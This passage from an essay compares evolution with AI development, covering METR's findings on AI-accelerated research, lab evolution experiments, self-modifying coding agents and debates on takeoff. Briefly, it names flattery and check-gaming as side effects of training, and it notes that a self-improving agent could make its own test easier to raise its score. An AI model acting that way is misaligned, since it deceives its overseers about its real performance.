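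METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* investigated the later change. EconoTimes reports in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that progress on Anthropic's index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimated that progress in capabilities more broadly was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

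That is the first of Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff, and it led some forecasters to expect the rest soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note METR's guess that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

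The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up Anthropic's progress about a year after it sped up OpenAI's. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough.

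Analysts also disagree about whether the data show a change in slope or a sudden jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a substantial jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in slope, but not against this combination. With so few models on the graph, which shape fits better depends heavily on which models an analyst includes.

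The next few models should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic gained from a training method that it adopted late, its progress should continue at roughly the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects something like the second outcome. According to Lorica, he thinks there could be a burst of breakthroughs in AI training methods, like the one in mathematics, as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

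## Experiments that try to produce transitions in cells and in software

Genomes and fossils record transitions that happened under uncontrolled conditions. Some biologists and programmers try to produce transitions in experiments, so that they can repeat them and change one condition at a time. The results are evidence about how improbable a transition is and whether joining simpler units produces complexity.

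### Yeast that stays together

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations of it in shaken tubes of liquid food. Once a day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, or later spun them in a centrifuge for ten seconds, and moved only the bottom tenth of a millilitre to fresh food. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured any mutation that kept cells together. After 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. The clusters had a 34% fitness advantage over single cells under this selection, but apparently a 10% disadvantage without it.

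A snowflake yeast cluster forms when daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after dividing. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces this to a single mutation, the loss of the ACE2 gene, and reports that clusters can evolve in as little as 7 days. The cells in a cluster usually descend from one recent ancestor and are almost genetically identical, so Hamilton's rule predicts little conflict among them.

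Selection soon acted on whole clusters. When Ratcliff and colleagues gave some populations only 5 minutes to settle, the clusters evolved within 35 transfers to grow to more than twice their earlier size before shedding a branch. In the main experiment, a few cells began to die at points where a branch could break off, which let large clusters produce a larger number of smaller offspring. Dying cells never made up more than 2% of the total, and the single-celled ancestor could already self-destruct in this way.

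Ratcliff and colleagues claimed only to have produced the first steps towards multicellular life. When they separated the cells with enzymes, each one grew into a new cluster, whereas most cells in an animal's body can't grow into a new animal. But when they kept three populations for 35 transfers without selection for settling, none went back to living as single cells.

Experiments have found similar results in another yeast species and under a different kind of selection. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure in a dairy yeast whose ancestors separated from those of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Clusters appeared in all ten populations by the tenth round. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* reports that clusters also outcompeted single cells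 in yeast that lacked a gene controlling cell division, even though the researchers only grew and diluted the cultures.

Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, ran the experiment for much longer. They deleted the gene ACE2 to make snowflake yeast, then selected 15 populations for size every day for 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. Five populations could not use oxygen, five depended on it, and five could grow either way. Only the five that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. The average radius of their clusters rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the number of cells per cluster rose from about 100 to about 450,000.

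Two changes made this possible. The cells became longer, which reduced crowding inside the cluster. Later, branches grew around one another, so a cluster held together even when the connection between two cells broke. Clusters that had been weaker than gelatin became as tough as wood.

All 15 populations faced the same strong selection for size, but it wasn't enough to make the clusters that used oxygen grow beyond microscopic size. Bozdag and colleagues attribute this to competition for scarce oxygen, which puts large clusters at a disadvantage.

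The experiment has since passed 1,000 days. Tong and Datta (2025) report that yeast in ten populations doubled their whole genome within the first 50 days, from two sets of chromosomes to four, and kept the extra sets for the next 950 days. In Quanta Magazine's *Genome duplication is a radical evolutionary gamble* (2026), Ratcliff calls duplication "a cheap and easy way to generate a bunch of heritable variation". Biologists think only a tiny fraction of such duplications last in nature.

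The speed of yeast's first step toward multicellularity is consistent with multicellular life having evolved many times. It provides little evidence about how likely the eukaryotic cell was to evolve, because yeast is already a eukaryote and its clusters consist of copies of one cell.

### Implanting bacteria in a fungus

Joining different organisms is harder. In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) softened the cell wall of the mould *Rhizopus microsporus* with enzymes. They then pierced it with a hollow needle whose opening was at most a thousandth of a millimetre wide and injected 1 to 30 bacteria at a time.

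The researchers first put the gut bacterium *E. coli* into the fungus. The bacteria multiplied quickly, the fungus built internal walls around them, and the team found none in the spores by which the fungus reproduces. The researchers then took *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which lives naturally inside some strains of the same fungus, and put it into a strain that normally lacks it. This time a few spores contained bacteria.

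The bacteria carried a fluorescent label, so a sorting machine could pick out the spores that contained them. The team divided the glowing spores from one injected fungus into ten lines and repeated the cycle of growth and sorting up to ten times. The share of spores with bacteria rose from 0.01% to as much as 24.1%. In the first round, only 6.3% of spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 63% of spores without them. By the tenth round, 75% of spores with bacteria germinated, and the team could no longer detect a difference from spores without them.

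The fungus seems to have done most of the adapting. Giger and colleagues found new mutations in the fungus but none in the bacterium, and the evolved fungus did just as well when the team gave it the original bacterium. The bacterium supplied its new host with rhizoxin, a toxin that the host strain could not make alone. But when the team stopped sorting, the original pairing almost disappeared within one round, and the evolved pairing within four or five.

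*M. rhizoxinica* was already adapted to life inside this species, so Gassler, Giger and colleagues repeated the experiment with *Ralstonia pickettii*, which usually lives free in soil and water (*Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, 2025). After three separate injections, 2.8% to 11.1% of the spores with bacteria germinated, compared with about 52% in the uninjected strain. Germination improved in all three cases over the next few rounds. The team continued one of the three to round 20, and by then many of the fungus's defence genes had become less active.

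Gassler and colleagues describe this as a shift from antagonism to commensalism, a relationship in which one partner benefits and the other is unharmed. That description understates the harm to the fungus. In one of their tests at round 20, 42% of spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 67% of spores without them, and the fungus took about 112 minutes to double in mass instead of 98. The later results also come from a single injection, so they may not be typical.

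Neither experiment recreates the origin of the eukaryotic cell. The host was a modern fungus with a nucleus and mitochondria, the bacteria were injected with a needle, and both partners could still live apart. The experiments do show why a merger might fail even if the partners have complementary abilities. The first implanted bacteria cut germination by nine-tenths, and Giger and colleagues used a sorting machine to preserve the pairing until the bacteria did less harm. In nature, the bacterium would have had to provide some immediate benefit, perhaps a toxin that deterred predators. Bacteria may enter other cells fairly often but only rarely form lasting partnerships.

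### Tierra and Avida

Programmers can observe many more generations than biologists can. For his Tierra experiment, described in 1991, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program that copied itself and let it multiply in a simulated computer. Copying errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processor time. Ray set the programs no goal, but some evolved into parasites that relied on their neighbours' copying instructions. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that some programs also evolved symbiosis.

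Parasites can evolve in yeast experiments too. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes single cells that grow faster than snowflake clusters but also attach to the clusters and sink with them. Outsiders can therefore exploit a cluster even when its own cells are closely related.

Avida resembles Tierra, but it gives programs extra processor time for performing calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex functions evolve. They rewarded a series of logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest operation compares two numbers digit by digit. In nearly half the populations, programs evolved it by building on code for simpler operations. Some mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared. When the researchers rewarded only the hardest operation, no population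 evolved it.

This is good evidence that a function that is practically unreachable in one step can be reached through useful intermediate steps. It doesn't show that such steps exist for any particular feature of cells or minds, since Lenski and colleagues chose the rewards that made the intermediate steps useful.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written program that copies itself, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random characters. Its "soup" contained 131,072 programs, each 64 characters long, in a language with ten instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result, and separated the halves, without rewarding any program for what it did. A program could overwrite any part of the joined text, so both halves could change.

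Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so the initial random text rarely contained a self-copying program that succeeded. Takeovers were about as common when the team switched off random mutation. In a version based on the Z80, a real processor, several takeovers often occurred in succession as programs with better copying methods replaced earlier ones.

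No self-copying program arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although handwritten ones spread readily once the team added them. The shortest the team could write had 60 characters, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If only one exact sequence of 25 characters worked, a random draw would find it about once in 256^25, or 10^60, attempts. The same transition was common in another language, so it is hard to estimate the odds of a biological step without knowing the chemistry involved.

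### Whether mergers drive complexity

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads this research at Google, argues more broadly in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that evolution produces greater complexity mainly through symbiogenesis, in which things that already reproduce merge into a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. He thinks mutation mostly refines what mergers have created. The mitochondrion is the standard biological example, and he sees a similar process in the soup, where short pieces of code that get copied combine into longer ones.

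Agüera y Arcas and his team have since tested part of this idea in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They developed a way to detect individual self-copying programs, including those that die out before taking over, and then compared the soup with searches in which programs never interact.

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first self-copying program |
|---|---|
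| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random text, every character equally likely | 29 million |
| Random text, with the character frequencies of a soup near takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random text, half of it instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Gradual mutation of 1% of characters at a time, every character equally likely | 440 million |

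Interaction was about six times as efficient as drawing new random text and nearly 90 times as efficient as uninformed mutation at a similar rate of change. But the best random search was about 50 times as efficient as interaction. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in the soup is not an unusually powerful search method. That seems right, though the fastest searches had an advantage because people who understood the language chose which characters to favour.

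The team also blocked mergers directly, by cancelling any interaction that built too many mergers on top of earlier ones. They counted a merger whenever the computer copied neighbouring characters together for the first time. Self-copying programs still appeared, but they no longer took over the soup. Under the strictest limits that allowed copying, they appeared only somewhat more slowly.

The first self-copying programs in this system can therefore arise without mergers. The experiment doesn't settle whether mergers drive the later growth in complexity, which is the more important part of Agüera y Arcas's view. Knierim and colleagues still think living things benefit greatly from recombining genetic material, but they don't consider the soup a good model of that process.

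Support for the broader view has to come mostly from biology, where the evidence is mixed. Mitochondria and plastids show that mergers can have enormous consequences. But if Kay and colleagues' dates are right, much of the eukaryotic cell's complexity may have evolved before it acquired the mitochondrion.

### Language models as a source of variation

Random search in the soup improved when people made useful characters more likely. Language models can do something similar for much longer programs, because they have learned from human code which changes are likely to work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to produce the variation in an evolutionary search.

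*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and usually an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and has a language model modify them. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions, the best ones join the population, and the process repeats. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system preserves variety, for example by evolving several groups separately, so that one early success doesn't displace every other approach.

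Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Other developers soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

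Finding a good test can take people longer than writing the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search over coding agents that edit their own code. The system's name comes partly from a theoretical machine that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It starts with a coding agent, a language model together with code that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent examines its failures on a benchmark, proposes an improvement, and edits its own code to make it. If the new version can still edit code, it joins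 an archive of possible parents. The system favours parents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.

Each run produced 80 new agents, and a run on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, took about two weeks. The team also used Polyglot, which has coding tasks in several languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
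| SWE-bench, with the model used during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after evolution on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, tasks used during evolution | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after evolution on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The best agent scored higher on the Polyglot tasks used to select it than on the whole benchmark, which suggests some overfitting. The 50% score on SWE-bench may be inflated for the same reason. But much of the gain was real, since the improvements carried over to other models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen.

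Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, or when they used a fixed agent to make all the changes. The archive included two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent that had scored worse than their own parents, much as in Avida.

The underlying language model never changed during a run. Evolution improved the code around it, for instance by making file edits more precise and by having the agent attempt a problem several times and use another model to pick the best answer. That last change introduced a simple division of labour but did not amount to a transition in individuality.

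Later systems give the agent more control over the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls Hyperagents and a similar system "fully open-ended".

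### Open-ended evolution and breeding

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of things. It is premature to call a system "fully open-ended" when its method of modifying itself can be edited but nobody has yet shown that it produces lasting novelty. None of these experiments has produced an open-ended series of major transitions. Snowflake yeast has become larger and tougher over thousands of generations, but it remains a cluster of broadly similar cells. The coding agents became better at coding. The Z80 soup produced several takeovers in a row, but each replaced one way of copying with another.

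Longer runs might change this. Ratcliff's team intends to continue its experiment for decades, and even 3,000 generations is very short by evolutionary standards. But more time may not be enough. In nature, organisms are part of one another's environment, so a successful adaptation changes the problem that others face. This happened to some extent in Tierra, where a spreading parasite put new pressure on its hosts. A fixed benchmark doesn't change as agents improve, and once an agent solves every task, a better agent can't score higher.

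The AI systems are therefore closer to breeding than to natural selection. A breeder decides which animals reproduce, and an evaluator selects which programs reproduce by a standard that people set. The yeast experiments also involve human choice, and Ratcliff has compared them to the breeding of corn and dogs. The fungus experiments show the role of human selection even more clearly, since the new partnership soon disappeared without the sorting machine. The random soup comes closest to evolution without a breeder, but its programs have mostly become better at copying themselves and show no sign of the general abilities that AI developers want.

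Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, which would remove the fixed goal. Keeping the new tasks worthwhile would be difficult. An agent that could freely rewrite its own test could raise its score by making the test easier, so developers have a reason to keep control of the test even if they automate the rest of the search.

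## Design, selection pressure and timescale compared

Critics of the comparison between evolution and AI development point to three differences. Engineers design AI systems, whereas nobody designed the brain. Training rewards things other than survival and reproduction. AI development also has no obvious equivalent of an animal generation. Each difference undermines only the predictions that assume the two processes are alike in that respect.

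### Engineers in the place of evolution

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defines the analogy he rejects by three ingredients. First, people write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which automatically searches for an inner algorithm. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people may not understand how the resulting inner algorithm works. Third, the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, so it can answer a hard question without further help from the outer algorithm, just as a person can answer one without further evolution.

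Byrnes thinks AGI could easily arrive with only two of these three ingredients. For example, developers might remain the main designers and use an automated search only to tune a few settings, such as the number of layers. Or the system might have to keep learning while it works on a problem, as people do, so the outer algorithm would never stop running.

He expects engineers to take over evolution's role as designer, as they did with flight, and he notes that people wrote every learning algorithm in common use. More generally, he argues that automated search suits algorithms that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run, such as an image classifier, which has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. It suits learning algorithms less well because they rest on a few simple principles and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

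Slow runs also provide little feedback. Suppose a search builds a learning algorithm, lets it learn for a month, scores it, and starts again with a changed design. Ten years would allow 120 rounds. If each round showed only whether the new design beat the old one, the search would gain at most 120 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Trying 1,000 designs in each round and keeping the best would raise this to about 1,200 bits, because picking one out of 1,000 gives about 10 bits per round. That may be enough to tune settings, but Byrnes doubts that so little information could specify a learning algorithm no programmer had thought of.

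He prefers to compare the genome with source code. The table shows his mapping next to the analogy he rejects. Some details of the rejected analogy come from replies to his essay.

| In biology | Evolution analogy | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers who write and revise the code |
| Genome | No clear counterpart | Source code for training and running the model |
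| Learning within a lifetime | What a trained model picks up while in use | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | What a trained model does | What a trained model does |

The choice of mapping affects forecasts of takeoff. The evolution analogy allows for a sharp left turn, in which a learning process inside the model improves its capabilities faster than training does. In Byrnes's mapping, training corresponds to human learning, so there is no equivalent jump. Byrnes still expects a sudden takeoff, but he thinks it will come from somebody writing a much better learning algorithm.

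Several people replied to the essay that it understates how much search already does. Researchers had made models far more capable while changing the outer algorithm very little. Gradient descent found the procedure that lets GPT-3 perform a new task after reading a few examples (few-shot learning), and nobody at OpenAI wrote it. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 does learn something in this way, but not enough to build up a new body of knowledge.

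Another commenter pointed to 2021 work in which Co-Reyes and colleagues used evolutionary search to find formulas for reinforcement learning. The search rediscovered a well-known method. Byrnes calculated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, since it chose among no more than 2^104 formulas. People had written the thousands of lines of code around the formula and made sure that the known method was among the options.

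Counting bits supports his case for learning algorithms but weakens it for trained models. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the code that trained it. Engineers design the learning algorithm, but search determines nearly everything the model knows and much of how it uses that knowledge. Whether the engineers or the search counts as the lead designer therefore depends on whether "the AGI" means the learning algorithm or the trained model.

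Byrnes also expected a learner found by search to run slowly. Neural networks compute mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. If a task requires sorting a list, training may have to build a sorting procedure out of multiplications, which could be many orders of magnitude slower than ordinary sorting code. One commenter estimated that the slowdown would probably be well under tenfold if engineers choose a suitable architecture. Today's agents avoid part of the problem because they can write and run ordinary code.

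Organisms have to function at every stage of their evolution. Möller, Speck and colleagues (2025), in *Transition Processes in Technological Systems*, quote the zoologist Günther Osche's remark that nature cannot put up a sign reading "closed for reconstruction". If the host of the mitochondrion was an archaeon, for example, its descendants had to stay alive while they replaced the lipids in their membranes. An AI developer can abandon a design, spend months on a new one that doesn't work yet, and release it only when it does. A biological barrier that existed because the intermediate forms would have died is therefore a poor reason to expect a barrier in AI. Möller and colleagues also describe lock-in, in which established systems become hard to replace, and this would constrain developers to some extent if an AI design needed new chips and new software.

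### How Byrnes's expectations look in 2026

Byrnes was largely right that humans would write the learning algorithms. Leading models still learn by gradient descent, in networks built on the transformer, a design that human researchers published in 2017. No automated search has replaced gradient descent with a method that people can't understand.

His doubts about the third ingredient have held up less well. In 2021 he did not think later versions of GPT would lead to AGI. If he was wrong, he expected it would be because they had learned to update their parameters while working. Agents in 2026 mostly run with fixed parameters, yet they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is closer to the case he considered unlikely, in which training builds both a large store of knowledge and a way to extend it.

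In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes concedes that he would probably have been surprised by what language models can now do. He also withdraws his earlier prediction that they would "plateau", pointing out that chess programs have not plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He thinks language models get most of their power from imitating people and will struggle with problems unlike anything in their training data, so he still expects a different kind of AI to overtake them. The revised prediction is more careful but harder to test, since a language model could improve at almost everything without refuting it.

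AI systems have also begun to do some of the designing. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. A model that reads code, forms a hypothesis and runs a test works more like an engineer than like natural selection, so this fits Byrnes's mapping better than the evolution analogy. But it weakens his assumption that people will understand the learning algorithm because people wrote it.

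### What each process rewards

In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, lists the pressures on animals and on language models. He considers the difference in what gets rewarded more important than any difference in hardware or learning method. This table follows his list, with market success as a separate row.

| Pressure | What it rewards | What it changes | Likely side effect |
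|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Surviving offspring | Which genes become common | Fear, curiosity, drives for status and reproduction |
| Text prediction | A high probability for the next fragment | Every parameter | Imitation of any kind of human writing |
| Human ratings | Answers that people prefer | Parameters, or which version a company releases | Flattery |
| Task rewards | Results that pass a check | Parameters | Guessing what the check requires |
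| Market success | Use and revenue | Which models a company keeps developing | Strength in whatever customers pay for |

Karpathy uses these differences to explain why language models are so uneven in ability. Animals live among rivals and predators and face many kinds of problem at once. For them, he writes, "failing at any task means death". Models that could not count the letters in "strawberry" faced no comparable penalty, so training put little pressure on them to learn how.

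He overstates the contrast, because natural selection produces uneven abilities too. An animal dies only if it fails at something its way of life requires. Fish in dark caves, for example, have lost their eyes without harm. People may not notice this unevenness because they judge animals by what each species needs but judge AI by the full range of human work.

Natural selection also stops favoring intelligence when something else becomes more important. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes an argument he attributes to the writer Gwern and to Carl Shulman. Birds may have a kind of brain that would become more capable if it grew, but a bird with a much larger brain could not fly. Human ancestors benefited from each small gain in intelligence because they had hands that could use tools and could process food outside the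 body, which left more energy for the brain.

If this is right, the sudden rise of humans came partly from a change in what was rewarded, much as Christiano argues, and the brain's design may have long been capable of more. For AI, the equivalent question is whether developers keep gaining from more capable models. At present they do, and models don't face the limit that flight places on the size of a bird's brain. But a company can also gain by making a model cheaper or more pleasant to use, and those improvements need not bring it closer to AGI.

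### Starting from human text

A trait that natural selection favoured in animals can appear in AI by two routes. Training might reward the same trait, or the model might learn it from human writing. The second route has no parallel in evolution, because no organism began life with a written record of another species' thinking.

Karpathy calls language models "ghosts" for this reason. He introduced the term in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to an interview in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued for machines that learn from experience as animals do. According to Patel, Sutton believes that building a squirrel's mind would get engineers most of the way to AGI. Karpathy replies that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built that ability in. Engineers have no practical way to repeat evolution,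 but they can also give a model a great deal to start from by training it to imitate documents from the internet, a stage Karpathy calls "crappy evolution".

Patel objects that evolution and pretraining supply different things. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes. Byrnes puts the number of connections in the cortex at more than 100 trillion. Even at one bit per connection, that would be about 17,000 times as much information as in the genome. The number of connections may greatly overstate what a brain stores, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store nothing. But the gap is so large that most of what an adult knows can't have come from the genome. Evolution mainly supplied a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge directly.

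Karpathy accepts much of this but thinks that a model learning to predict text in pretraining both absorbs facts and develops internal procedures for solving problems, including the ability to learn from examples in its input. He suspects that the facts hold models back, because models rely on them when they should be reasoning. He wants researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls a "cognitive core".

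Byrnes had noticed a related difficulty in 2021. If a developer rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook, the model can succeed by learning from the book during the test or by already knowing what is in it. The more it knows at the start, the less the reward encourages learning. This conflict didn't arise in evolution, because the genome is too small to hold a textbook's contents. According to Patel, Gwern thinks evolution favours learning only for a narrow range of skills, between those it hardwires into the genome and those not important enough to learn at all. Karpathy replied that unpredictable, fast-changing environments favour learning, because evolution can't build in the right behaviour in advance.

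The small size of the genome may have pushed evolution towards flexible learners. Language models have no such constraint, and they acquired broad competence without first becoming good learners. In animals, learning ability came first. This difference is one reason the history of animal intelligence is a poor guide to which abilities AI will acquire next.

Human text also weakens the claims about improbability and the computation required, because a model that learns from it doesn't have to evolve language again, and the estimate of 10^41 FLOP includes work whose results people have already written down.

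However, relying on text might limit what AI models can learn. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that no model, whatever its size, can learn from data missing from its training set. He thinks this matters little for routine work but is a serious barrier to expanding knowledge.

### Generations and training steps

Natural selection and gradient descent both make improvements in small steps, but the amount of feedback per step is very different. A mutation arises at random, and selection acts on it only through the number of descendants its carriers leave. If each parent in an asexual lineage has two offspring and only the fitter one survives, selection provides one bit of information per generation. Sexual reproduction can speed this up by combining useful mutations from different parents.

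Gradient descent calculates a correction for every parameter at once, so it doesn't have to try a change to find out whether it helps. If a model gives a fragment of text a probability of one in four, seeing that fragment provides −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits of information. A batch of 4 million such fragments would provide up to 8 million bits, and one training step can use all of them.

In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden and Faltings (2025) compare the random weights of an untrained network to a population full of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies whatever reduces error. But the network gets this variation only once, while evolution keeps adding new variation to organisms that already work. Training on a new objective changes weights throughout the network and can destroy what it has learned. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples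 into the new training data, but Erden and Faltings think this becomes impractical for a system that must keep learning for years.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is closer to natural selection in how little feedback it provides. If an agent works for an hour and a program then marks the result right or wrong, the hour yields at most one bit of feedback. Feedback was even scarcer for the agents Karpathy worked on at OpenAI, which operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that began by pressing keys at random hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. He says such agents became feasible only when developers could start from a language model.

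These differences make it impossible to convert evolutionary time into development time at a fixed rate. At 25 years a generation, the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor amount to 240,000 generations. How long AI developers would need for the same number of steps depends on what counts as a generation in AI development. The speeds below are invented but plausible.

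| Counterpart of one generation | Speed | Time for 240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One step of gradient descent | 10,000 a day | 24 days |
| One small experiment | 1,000 a day | 8 months |
| One new version of a model | 2 a year | 120,000 years |

The longest time is almost 2 million times the shortest, and biology gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Möller and colleagues compare generations of organisms with versions of a product. That comparison is reasonable for studying how technologies replace one another, but it doesn't make 120,000 years a forecast for AI, because engineers can change far more between two versions than evolution changes between parent and child.

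Evolution did not proceed at a constant rate either. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes goes through more than 600,000 generations during one human generation. Erden and Faltings also argue that complexity has grown exponentially over the history of life, as later organisms reused what earlier ones had evolved. Some genes act as switches for whole programs of development. In one experiment with fruit flies, changing the control of eye development made eye-like structures grow on the wings. A single mutation can have a much larger effect in a lineage with such switches than in one without them, so a million years may produce more change late in evolution than early on.

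Karpathy nevertheless uses waiting times as a rough guide to difficulty. He tells Patel that bacteria existed for 2 billion years and "nothing happened", which suggests to him that complex cells were hard to evolve, whereas intelligence followed fairly soon after animals. He presents this as an intuition, and the earlier evidence weakens it. If Kay and colleagues' gene dates are right, a good deal happened during those 2 billion years. If the eukaryotic cell was a hard step, we can infer very little about its difficulty from the length of the wait.

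### Passing on what a model has learned

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes the sudden human advance to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned. Patel put the argument to Karpathy and added that AI gets this kind of inheritance automatically, since developers can train a new model on the same text as an old one, or on the old one's output.

Karpathy's answer was "yes and no", because models inherit human culture but had not developed their own. He imagined a large shared notebook that models would edit as they worked, or a book that one model wrote for others to read. In October 2025 he saw nothing like either, and thought models were still too childlike to create them.

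Developers have since made some progress by having models keep notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares the loss of what a model learns during a conversation to amnesia. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a model saves notes and reads them at the start of its next task. Kimi K2.5 treated every note as important and brought up irrelevant ones, while Claude ignored a note that didn't matter. The post predicts that such memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Such notes are a simple form of inherited learning, though they preserve only what a model writes down.

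Copying a model's parameters would preserve more. Developers can already duplicate a trained model exactly, which no animal can do with its brain. Combining what many copies have learned separately is harder. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicts that within a decade or two, billions of AI systems will be able to copy and merge all their learning. If developers make this possible, AI would accumulate experience in a way that neither genes nor human culture allows, and the pace of genetic or cultural evolution would be a bad guide to the pace of AI development after that.

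Developers can also copy from one another. Bacteria similarly exchange genes, and the merger that produced mitochondria brought a whole genome into another lineage. Animals rarely acquire genes from other species, so bats could not get their wings from birds. In AI, a company can adopt a competitor's published method within months or start from another developer's released model. Möller and colleagues cite the economist W. Brian Arthur's view that radically new technologies come from combining older ones rather than from a long series of small changes. This view gives the merger claim some support for technology in general, but engineers choose the parts and redesign them to fit, so they don't have to wait for an accidental merger.

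### Copying evolution's results

Foresight, human text and the freedom to copy seem to give engineers an advantage over evolution. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Bioanchors 2* (2026) that some of these shortcuts also make AI look closer to AGI than it is. He compares developing AGI to trying to build a bacterium from scratch that works very differently from natural bacteria but can grow, repair itself, compete and evolve as they do.

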